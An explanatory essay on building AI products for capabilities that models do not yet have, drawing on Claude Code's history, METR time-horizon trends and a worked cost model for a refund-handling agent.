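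In September 2024, Cherny was on a small team at Anthropic that explored possible products. To learn how programs communicate with Anthropic's models, he wrote a simple chat program that ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. He then gave the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and asked it what music he was listening to. It wrote a short script that looked up the song in his music player. Cherny hadn't expected that it could do that.

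This first success came from better elicitation, since the model already had the ability and one new tool was enough to reveal it. Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Cherny saw a "product overhang" at the time, meaning that models could already do far more than existing products let them do. At that point he was building for a capability that models already had.

Cherny told Y Combinator that the model was "not very good at coding yet". He used the tool mainly to run Git, which tracks changes to code, and his colleagues used it for low-risk jobs such as writing tests. His first announcement inside Anthropic got two likes, according to the second Versolexis transcript. Still, within days an engineer who sat across from him was using the prototype to code, and use inside the company then rose steeply.

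Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025. Cherny has given different figures for how much of his code it was writing by then. He told Y Combinator "maybe like 10%". In the other interview he remembered maybe 20% in February, maybe 30% in May, and 100% from November. WorkOS, a software company that wrote up a further interview with him, gives 10–20% for the early period. These figures are all from memory, but in each account the early share is a fifth or less. The share also depends on how much work Cherny chose to give the tool, so it can't be compared directly with Siri's success rate.

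The later change was large. In a December 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Cherny wrote that he had merged 259 sets of code changes in 30 days and that Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, had written every line. A year earlier, he added, Claude had struggled to write simple terminal commands without errors.

### The argument for building ahead

Cherny advises startup founders to find something that models do badly now and will soon do well. Describing Anthropic's approach, he told Y Combinator, "We build for the model six months from now." A company that builds for today's model may find customers sooner, but he expects a competitor that builds for the next one to overtake it.

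His second reason is that work to get around a model's current weaknesses doesn't last. In his experience, extra scaffolding might improve performance by 10–20%, but the next model makes that gain worthless. He advises teams to treat all scaffolding as "technical debt", programmers' term for work that will have to be redone later. By his account, no part of Claude Code in early 2026 was more than six months old. The team kept it in the terminal partly because they couldn't think of a more elaborate interface that would still be useful six months later.

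Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, argued much the same in April 2025, in an interview transcribed in Metacast's *OpenAI's CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks* (2025). He said that databases might improve by 5% in two years, while AI let computers do something new every two months. He told developers whose product was right at the edge of what models could do, "Keep going because you're doing something right", and said that a product that barely worked would work well within a few months. OpenAI therefore spent little effort on scaffolding, although Weil made an exception for kinds of error that a product must not make.

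Both men worked for companies that sell models, and those companies profit when developers build products that need the next one. An outside view comes from Ramp, a company whose chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, spoke to Cherny in Anthropic's *Office Hours*. Ramp tries to build for what models will do in three to six months, because a product designed for today's model may be out of date before it ships. Its engineers had removed scaffolding "over and over again" as models outgrew it. But Sengottuvelu also said that "we also need to make the product work today", since otherwise Ramp would have no business. (Anthropic published the conversation, and it is unlikely to have chosen a customer who regretted the approach.)

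Most of the examples Ramp gave were tools for its own staff. In one, Sengottuvelu had the model Claude Fable write software for Ramp's testing system, then ran it for several weeks in "shadow", alongside the existing software but without relying on it. Ramp looks for jobs like this, where a mistake can do only limited damage. The refund shop could also run its agent in shadow, comparing the agent's decisions with its staff's without sending any refunds.

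Anthropic's version of building ahead involves a good deal of waiting. Cherny's team often declines to write scaffolding because the next model may make it unnecessary. It also holds back finished features. Claude Code used to list every file the model read, because the model often opened the wrong one and the user had to notice. Cherny said the team could not have replaced this list with a short summary six months earlier. Anthropic's staff began using "auto mode", which lets Claude Code take many actions without asking permission, in January 2026. The company had outside testers attack it and released it to the public in March, according to Willison.

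### Products for 60%, 95% and 99.5%

Weil's most useful point for a developer is that a model's success rate determines both whether to build and what to build. He said that a model that is right 60% of the time calls for a very different product from one that is right 95% of the time, and that 99.5% calls for a different product again.

In 1,000 refunds, an agent with a 60% success rate makes 400 mistakes, one with 95% makes 50, and one with 99.5% makes five. Going from 95% to 99.5% adds only 4.5 percentage points but removes nine-tenths of the remaining mistakes. At 60%, the shop might use the agent to draft decisions for an employee to correct. At 95%, the agent could settle refunds alone if the shop can afford to correct 50 mistakes. At 99.5%, it might be trusted with larger sums.

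Demonstrating the higher level also takes many more passes. By the calculation used earlier for the shop, it takes 59 straight passes to show a true rate above 95% and 598 to show one above 99.5%.

Weil's distinction helps reconcile the two cases. Siri's success rate was close to his lowest level, but Apple had advertised a product that people could rely on without checking. Claude Code was also unreliable when Anthropic released it. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison about reading every permission request extremely carefully at the time and often refusing. But its users were programmers, who could read the code, run it and throw it away, so they could get some value from a tool that was often wrong, whereas a person waiting at an airport could not.

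A developer can therefore also be wrong about inability in a way that no statistics will reveal. The shop's finding that its agent falls short of 95% is sound, but the shop set that level for an agent that works alone. Concluding from this finding that the model is useless for refunds would be a mistake.

### Writing the test before the feature works

Anthropic recommends eval-driven development, which combines building ahead with a clear rule for when to launch. A team first decides what a planned feature should do and writes capability evaluations for it, before any agent can pass them. It then builds the feature and improves it against those tests. Anthropic says its own features are often good enough for present use but are also "bets on what models can do in a few months". A low pass rate shows how far a feature is from working as planned. When a new model comes out, the team reruns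 the whole suite to see which features now work.

Writing the tests first is useful even if the capability never arrives. It exposes disagreements about what the feature should do. Two engineers can read the same description and disagree about an unusual case, but they have to settle the question to write the same grader. Having tests also lets a team adopt new models faster. According to Anthropic, teams without evaluations need weeks to test a new model, while competitors with them can adjust their prompts and upgrade within days.

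OpenAI took a similar approach to deep research, a ChatGPT feature that spends up to half an hour reading sources on the web and writing a report. Weil said that his colleagues chose important questions, wrote excellent answers to them and turned these into evaluations while they were still designing the product. They then fine-tuned the model, and its rising scores persuaded them that they had a product. OpenAI could train the model until its bet paid off, rather than just wait to see whether it would.

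Evaluations written for today's models can fail to detect a better model's improvements. Qodo, a startup that makes a code-review tool, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's evaluations tested whether a model could write a piece of code in one attempt, and the new model's gains were on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo had to build new evaluations to see the improvement. If it had relied on the first result, it would have wrongly concluded that the model could do little more than its predecessor.

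The suite can also reward the wrong behavior. When Anthropic added web search to its Claude chat product, it needed tests for questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and for questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. A team that tests only the first kind may end up with a model that searches for nearly everything. For the same reason, the shop's suite has to include customers who aren't entitled to a refund.

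Little evidence yet shows that teams that write evaluations first choose better bets. According to Anthropic's own guide, Claude Code began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users, and the team added evaluations later. The makers of Bolt, an AI tool for building apps, also wrote their evaluations after the product already had many users. An evaluation can show that a feature works without showing that anybody wants it. The Claude Code team now runs its full suite on every new model, Willison reports, but before releasing a feature it also checks whether enough of Anthropic's employees keep using it.

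### What the success stories leave out

Claude Code is one success, and people hear about it because it succeeded. Suppose 100 teams each build a product for a capability that doesn't exist yet, and each has only a 5% chance of success. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is over 99%. At 50% each, it is practically certain. A known success is therefore almost no evidence about whether the true rate is 5% or 50%. Judging the advice would also require knowing how many teams followed it and failed, which nobody records.

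Cherny talks openly about his failures, but only in general terms. He says that about half his ideas are bad, and that most of the prototypes he built in his first month at Anthropic never came close to release. Interviewers naturally ask him about the prototype that became Claude Code. The failures also took little work. When a prototype takes one engineer a few days, it can fail without anyone outside the company noticing, so a company can tolerate many such failures.

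Apple's promise of June 2024 is a documented case of a company expecting a capability sooner than it arrived. Apple expected to have it within a year and sold phones by promising it. The capability arrived in some form after 27 months, too late to help customers who had bought a phone for a feature due in 12.

The story of Bolt is more ambiguous. Weil's interviewer, Lenny Rachitsky, told it in support of building ahead. Bolt's makers had worked for seven years on a product that was failing, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out and "everything worked". But no language model could write useful software seven years earlier, so the company can't have been building for one then. The story is at least as much about surviving long enough to be lucky, and Rachitsky would probably not have told it if the company had run out of money in its sixth year.

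Even Claude Code took longer than the six months in Cherny's rule. By his own estimates, it was writing at most a fifth of his code six months after he began the prototype, and it took 14 months to get to all of his code. Anthropic could afford to wait that long, but a startup with enough money for eight months would have run out when Claude Code was writing around 30% of Cherny's code and he was still using Cursor, a competing product, for most of it.

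Anthropic also knew more about future models than an ordinary developer could. Cherny says the company had long been training its models to be good first at coding, then at using tools, and then at using computers. Wu told Willison that the product and research teams often meet to discuss what the next generation of models should be able to do. When Cherny bet on better coding, he was betting that his own employer would achieve one of its main aims. The refund shop doesn't know whether any laboratory is working on how models handle customers who name one item and then correct it to another.

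That knowledge has made some of Cherny's forecasts very good. In May 2025 he told a conference that by the end of the year programmers might no longer need an IDE, the specialized editor in which they write code. He recalls that the audience gasped. He had extrapolated from the rising share of code that Claude wrote, and by November he had stopped editing code by hand. He was less accurate about his own product. He once predicted that something better would replace the terminal version in about three months, but people were still using it a year later.

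Inside knowledge isn't enough by itself either. Apple designed Siri, trained its own models and had seen the prototype, but its estimate was still off by more than a year. Its public deadline probably made matters worse, because a team that has promised a date can't quietly drop a bad idea the way Cherny dropped most of his.

### The refund shop's bet

The shop can make a small bet of this kind without knowing what the laboratories are planning. It writes a capability suite of 40 tickets in which a customer corrects an earlier statement. The present agent fails nearly all of them. The shop puts tickets that the agent already handles into a regression suite and sets aside 100 new tickets for testing each promising model.

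Before a new model arrives, the shop writes down what would count as success, how much it will spend, and when it will give up. Otherwise, a team that likes its product can always decide that the next model will be good enough. The required level stays at 95%. If the shop would accept less from a different product, such as an assistant for its staff, it should say so now and write a separate evaluation for that product, rather than lower the requirement after seeing a score.

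When a new model comes out, the developers run the capability suite with both the old prompt and a much shorter one. Suppose the agent now passes 30 of the 40 difficult tickets. That is encouraging, but difficult tickets are less common among real customers than in the suite, and the new model may be worse at something else. The developers therefore run the regression suite and then the 100 new tickets.

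Testing one model after another makes a lucky pass more likely, just as trying many prompts did. If five models each have a true rate of 90%, and the shop tests each on a new set of 100 tickets, the chance that at least one scores 95 or more is 26%. The opposite mistake is even more likely, since a model with a true rate of exactly 95% would score below 95 on about 38% of such tests. So when a score is near the line, the shop tests the model on several hundred more tickets before deciding whether to launch or reject it.

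The shop doesn't mention automatic refunds on its website until a model passes that longer test. If none does, the shop will have lost some of its developers' time, but no customer will have bought anything expecting automatic refunds.

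## How long a finding of inability lasts, and what to build meanwhile

The shop knows that one model, with one prompt and one set of tools, settled 44 of 50 sealed tickets. That will still be true in a year, unless the supplier changes the model without changing its name. But the conclusion people draw from the result may no longer hold. By then a colleague may remember only that "AI can't do refunds", even if nobody at the shop has tested the models then on sale.

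### Old models and general conclusions

Academic research has the same problem on a large scale. *Frontier Lag* covers 18,574 papers, published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested language models on work in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compares the most capable model each paper tested with the best one available at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag grew by about four points a year.

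The typical paper was behind on every assumption the researchers tried about test dates, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which assumption is right. Fewer than a fifth of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test, so for the rest they assumed it took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. If every undated test took place on the day of publication, the overall median would be 14.84 points, and if every one took place a year before publication, it would be 3.83. The researchers count 12 points as one generation of models, so the typical paper may be a third of a generation behind or more than a whole one.

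About half of the abstracts (52.5%) drew a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general, and the share rose each year. Even the full papers often left out details a reader would need to narrow the claim. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21% reported whether it was on.

The researchers did not rerun any of the studies, and they warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", since a newer model might fail the same tests. They found no sign that papers with negative conclusions used older models than papers with positive ones. But a model's age weakens a negative conclusion more than a positive one. If an old model could summarize a patient's notes, a new one very probably can too, but an old model's failure is little evidence of what a new one can do.

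They propose a checklist of 13 items as a remedy. The three most important are the exact model version, how the tested model compares with the best available, and whether reasoning was on, which together take about two sentences to report. The shop's record could begin, "On November 12, 2026, the agent passed 44 of 50 new tickets, against a requirement of 95%." It would then list the model version, the reasoning setting, the prompt, the tools, and the limits on time and cost. A reader a year later could see which of these have changed.

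### How fast models are improving at software

The best-known measure of the pace of improvement is METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

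If the trend holds, the wait for a longer horizon is

3.6 months × log₂(target / current horizon).

For a task that takes an expert 100 hours, that is 3.6 × log₂(100/27), or about seven months. A developer who found in November 2026 that models couldn't do 100-hour software tasks should therefore expect the best models to do about half of such tasks by mid-2027.

The seven months could easily be wrong, because the doubling time has changed before. In January, METR (2026) put it at 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 131 days since 2023, which would make the wait about 12 or eight months, respectively. The starting point is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. But the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3,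 because people differ so much in how long they take over the same task. If the 27 hours were off by that factor, the 100-hour task could be anywhere from two and a half to 11 months away.

Forecasters who know the data well have also changed their minds quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative. But the estimate's 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, was too wide to show whether the forecast needed correcting. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, though METR measured it on different tasks.

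### Why the trend can't date the refund agent

The shop's agent fails about one refund ticket in eight, even though an employee settles such a ticket in a few minutes and the model has a horizon of many hours. Task length alone therefore doesn't determine whether the agent succeeds. Part of the explanation is that a 50% horizon is the length of task a model completes only half the time, and no shop would accept that success rate.

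Horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's figures for GPT-5: two hours and 17 minutes at 50% success, but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR fits a curve in which the odds of failure rise as a power of the task's length. With GPT-5's two figures, the odds of failure for a task of t minutes are

(t / 137)^0.815.

At 95% success these odds are 1 to 19, which corresponds to a task length of just under four minutes. The 95% horizon is about a thirty-seventh of the 50% horizon. If later models have a curve of the same shape, and horizons double every 3.6 months, models would take about 19 more months to reach 95% success on a kind of task they complete half the time today.

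That is a rough illustration, since nobody has measured a 95% horizon well. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. The curve may also have the wrong shape at these task lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. If so, shortening a task from 25 minutes to four would barely raise the success rate. The paper also concludes that difficulty for AI increases much less between three minutes and 30 than between 30 minutes and five hours, though both are tenfold increases in length.

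Cotra's account of Opus 4.6 shows the same difference between occasional and reliable success. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

Progress also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. When researchers delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models.

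In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these results to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam estimated horizons for recent models from their scores on Epoch AI's index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

Some of that difference comes from whose time the two measures count. METR times people who are new to a task, whom it compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who has worked on OpenAI's code for two years might finish in 20 minutes what would take a newcomer a day, so "20 minutes" of OpenAI's work can be a much larger job than 20 minutes of METR's. Some of the delegated tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam points out. But METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than most paid work, with complete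 instructions and automatic scoring, and it has found that agents do worse on messier ones, so a developer should treat METR's horizons as close to the best case.

The gap may be widest on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and so reward a model for correct ones during training. Epoch AI thinks that work without such checks may not have sped up as much. METR's November update included some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

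The amount of a refund is easy to check, but working out which item the customer finally meant takes some judgment. METR's trend gives the shop good reason to expect better models soon, but it doesn't show when a model will stop making this particular mistake.

### Forecasting a single capability

Researchers have tried to predict when a particular ability will appear. This is difficult because accuracy on a task can stay at the level of guessing as models grow, then rise suddenly, a pattern researchers call emergence. Scores at the level of guessing give no indication of when the rise will come.

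Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get such a hint. When they fine-tuned models on a task, the rise appeared in smaller models, and with more fine-tuning data it appeared in even smaller ones. So they fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, recorded where the rise occurred, and fitted a curve to predict where it would occur without fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics and general knowledge, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing would have the ability.

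That was an improvement on guessing, but it only predicts when a model will do better than chance, and the shop's refund agent passed that point long ago. The prediction is also in training compute rather than months, and an outside developer rarely knows how much compute the next model will use.

The shop can still use the idea. Training on 256 examples improved the agent's handling of corrected orders, which is weak evidence that the skill isn't far beyond the agent's current ability. If no amount of training had helped, the shop would have less reason to expect the next model to handle corrected orders without training.

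The shop can make a simpler forecast by running the 40 difficult tickets on several older models and the present one. If the last four models from one supplier passed 1, 1, 2 and 2 tickets, the shop would have little reason to plan around the next release. Scores of 1, 6, 13 and 21 would make further improvement a good bet, although four scores are too few to predict when a model will be good enough. A flat record doesn't rule out a sudden jump. For example, the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% in March 2026 to nearly 100% later that year.

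### What the agent is worth at 88%

Nobody knows when a better model will arrive, so the shop has to work out what the present one is worth. Suppose each refund the agent settles correctly saves $4 of staff time, and each error that nobody catches costs $50, counting the money, the complaint and the customers who don't come back. Having an employee review a decision before the refund goes out costs $1.50. Assume for now that reviewers catch every error. A caught error saves nothing, because the employee still has to settle the case.

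If the agent is right with probability p, its average value per case is

without review: 4p − 50(1 − p)

with review: 4p − 1.50.

At 88%, the agent loses the shop $2.48 a case when it works alone and gains it $2.02 a case with review.

| Success rate | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −$6.80 | $1.70 |
| 88% | −$2.48 | $2.02 |
| 92.6% | $0.00 | $2.20 |
| 95% | $1.30 | $2.30 |
| 97% | $2.38 | $2.38 |
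| 99% | $3.46 | $2.46 |

An unsupervised agent breaks even at about 92.6% accuracy, so it would be profitable at the shop's required level of 95%. But at 95% the shop would still earn a dollar more per case by keeping the reviewers. It should drop them only when the expected cost of errors is less than the cost of review. Since review costs $1.50 per case and an error costs $50, the error rate would have to be below 3%. If an error cost $500, the agent would need to be right 99.7% of the time before it worked alone, while at $5 per error the shop could launch the 88% agent today without review.

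Cheap checking is one reason Claude Code could be useful while it was still unreliable and Siri could not.

The shop also doesn't need a more precise measurement to choose review. A score of 44 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 76% to 95.5%. Over that range, the unreviewed agent could lose as much as $9 a case or gain as much as $1.57, but the reviewed agent always gains at least $1.50.

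The shop does need to check its reviewers, because a person who sees 22 correct refunds for every three wrong ones may start approving them without reading. If reviewers miss a tenth of the errors, the gain falls from $2.02 to $1.42, and if they miss a third, it almost disappears. The shop can measure how many errors they miss by adding a few refunds it knows are wrong to the queue, with a safeguard that stops them from being paid.

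### Review, narrow, hold or wait

Each decision an employee reviews is also a graded trial on a real case, so within weeks the shop would have a much better estimate of the agent's success rate than its 50 sealed tickets can give.

Narrowing the task may be worth even more. Nearly all the agent's remaining failures involve customers who name one item and then correct it. Suppose 12 of every 100 tickets are like this, and the agent gets 1 of them right and 87 of the other 88. If the shop sends the 12 to its staff and lets the agent settle the rest alone, it gains 87 × $4 − $50, or $298 per 100 tickets, compared with $202 from reviewing everything.

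This works only if the shop can recognize a corrected order before the agent acts. Each one it misses costs about $45 on average, so the sorter has to catch at least 10 of the 12 to do better than full review. Mistakenly sending a simple ticket to the staff loses less than $4 in savings, so the shop should tell the sorter to send them any doubtful ticket.

The shop also noticed this pattern in the same tickets it would use to justify the plan. One failure in 88 simple tickets is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 95%, and at that rate the agent should still have a reviewer. The shop should therefore launch with review, count the errors on simple tickets, and stop reviewing those tickets once the evidence puts the success rate above 97%. Three errors or fewer in 260 new simple tickets would be enough.

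Holding back a finished product makes sense when neither review nor narrowing will work. Suppose reviewing a case costs $5, which is more than the agent can save, and the shop can't sort the difficult tickets from the rest, so nothing it launches now will make money. The shop handles 5,000 tickets a month, and finishing the product would take three months and cost $20,000. A later model that is right 98% of the time would gain $2.92 a case without review, or $14,600 a month.

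If the shop builds now and the model arrives after the work is done, it launches about three months sooner than if it had waited to start, which is worth $43,800. If the model never comes, the $20,000 is gone. Building now pays on average when the chance of getting the model is above

20,000 / (20,000 + 43,800) ≈ 31%.

But some of the work may not suit the new model. If the shop has to redo half of it, it pays another $10,000 and launches only a month and a half sooner, so the chance has to be above 63% for building early to be worthwhile. The parts most worth building early are those any model will need, such as the connection to the payment system, the tests and the reference solutions, while elaborate instructions to prevent one model's mistakes can wait.

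Waiting without building is better when a suitable model is unlikely, when most of the early work would be wasted, or when there are too few cases to recover the cost of that work. With 5,000 tickets a month, each month of waiting gives up the $10,100 the reviewed agent would earn, and a review system that costs $15,000 to set up pays for itself in about six weeks. With 100 tickets a month, it would take more than six years. A small shop is better off leaving refunds to its staff and looking again when somebody sells a finished product.

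A shop has less reason to wait for a better model if it can launch with review now and switch models later. In the meantime it earns money and collects test cases. The 98% model would then add 90 cents a case to the $2.02 the shop already earns, so if the forecast proves wrong, the shop loses much less than if it had waited.

### When to test again

Running the 40 difficult tickets once costs at most $16 at the shop's limit of 40 cents each. Staff time limits retesting more than money does. METR's evaluations involve about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day but typically take at least one to two weeks because staff have to restart failed runs, repair tasks and check for cheating. The shop can therefore run the cheap test often and save its new tickets for models that do well on it.

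To bring the agent to 95% overall, a new model would have to solve about two-thirds of the difficult tickets, or about 27 of the 40, without doing worse on the rest. A model with exactly this ability would score below 27 almost half the time, so a model goes on to the longer tests if it scores 22 or more. A model with the required ability would score below 22 only about 4% of the time, and a model that can solve only 40% of such tickets would reach 22 about as rarely.

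The shop should run the cheap test again when any of these things happens:

- A supplier releases a new model, or changes or retires the one the shop uses.
- A method that worked but cost too much gets cheaper. Pro mode, for example, would be worth trying if its price fell to 40 cents a ticket.
- Someone finds a prompt, tool or scaffold that solves even a few of the tickets the agent has always failed.
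- The shop changes its refund policy, or its customers start asking for different things. This can make a good agent worse as well as a poor one better.
- Three months pass without any of the above.

The three months are a convention, chosen because the time horizons METR measures roughly double in that period and because someone may have missed a model release. If the model failed by a wide margin, the retest can wait longer than if it fell two tickets short. If the failure has a cause outside the model, such as a law that requires a person to approve each refund, a new model is no reason to test again.

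Safety teams need to retest more often, because they don't control how other people set up the model. If a company released a model because it couldn't carry out an attack, and someone outside the company then publishes a better scaffold, the company has to retest the model with that scaffold.
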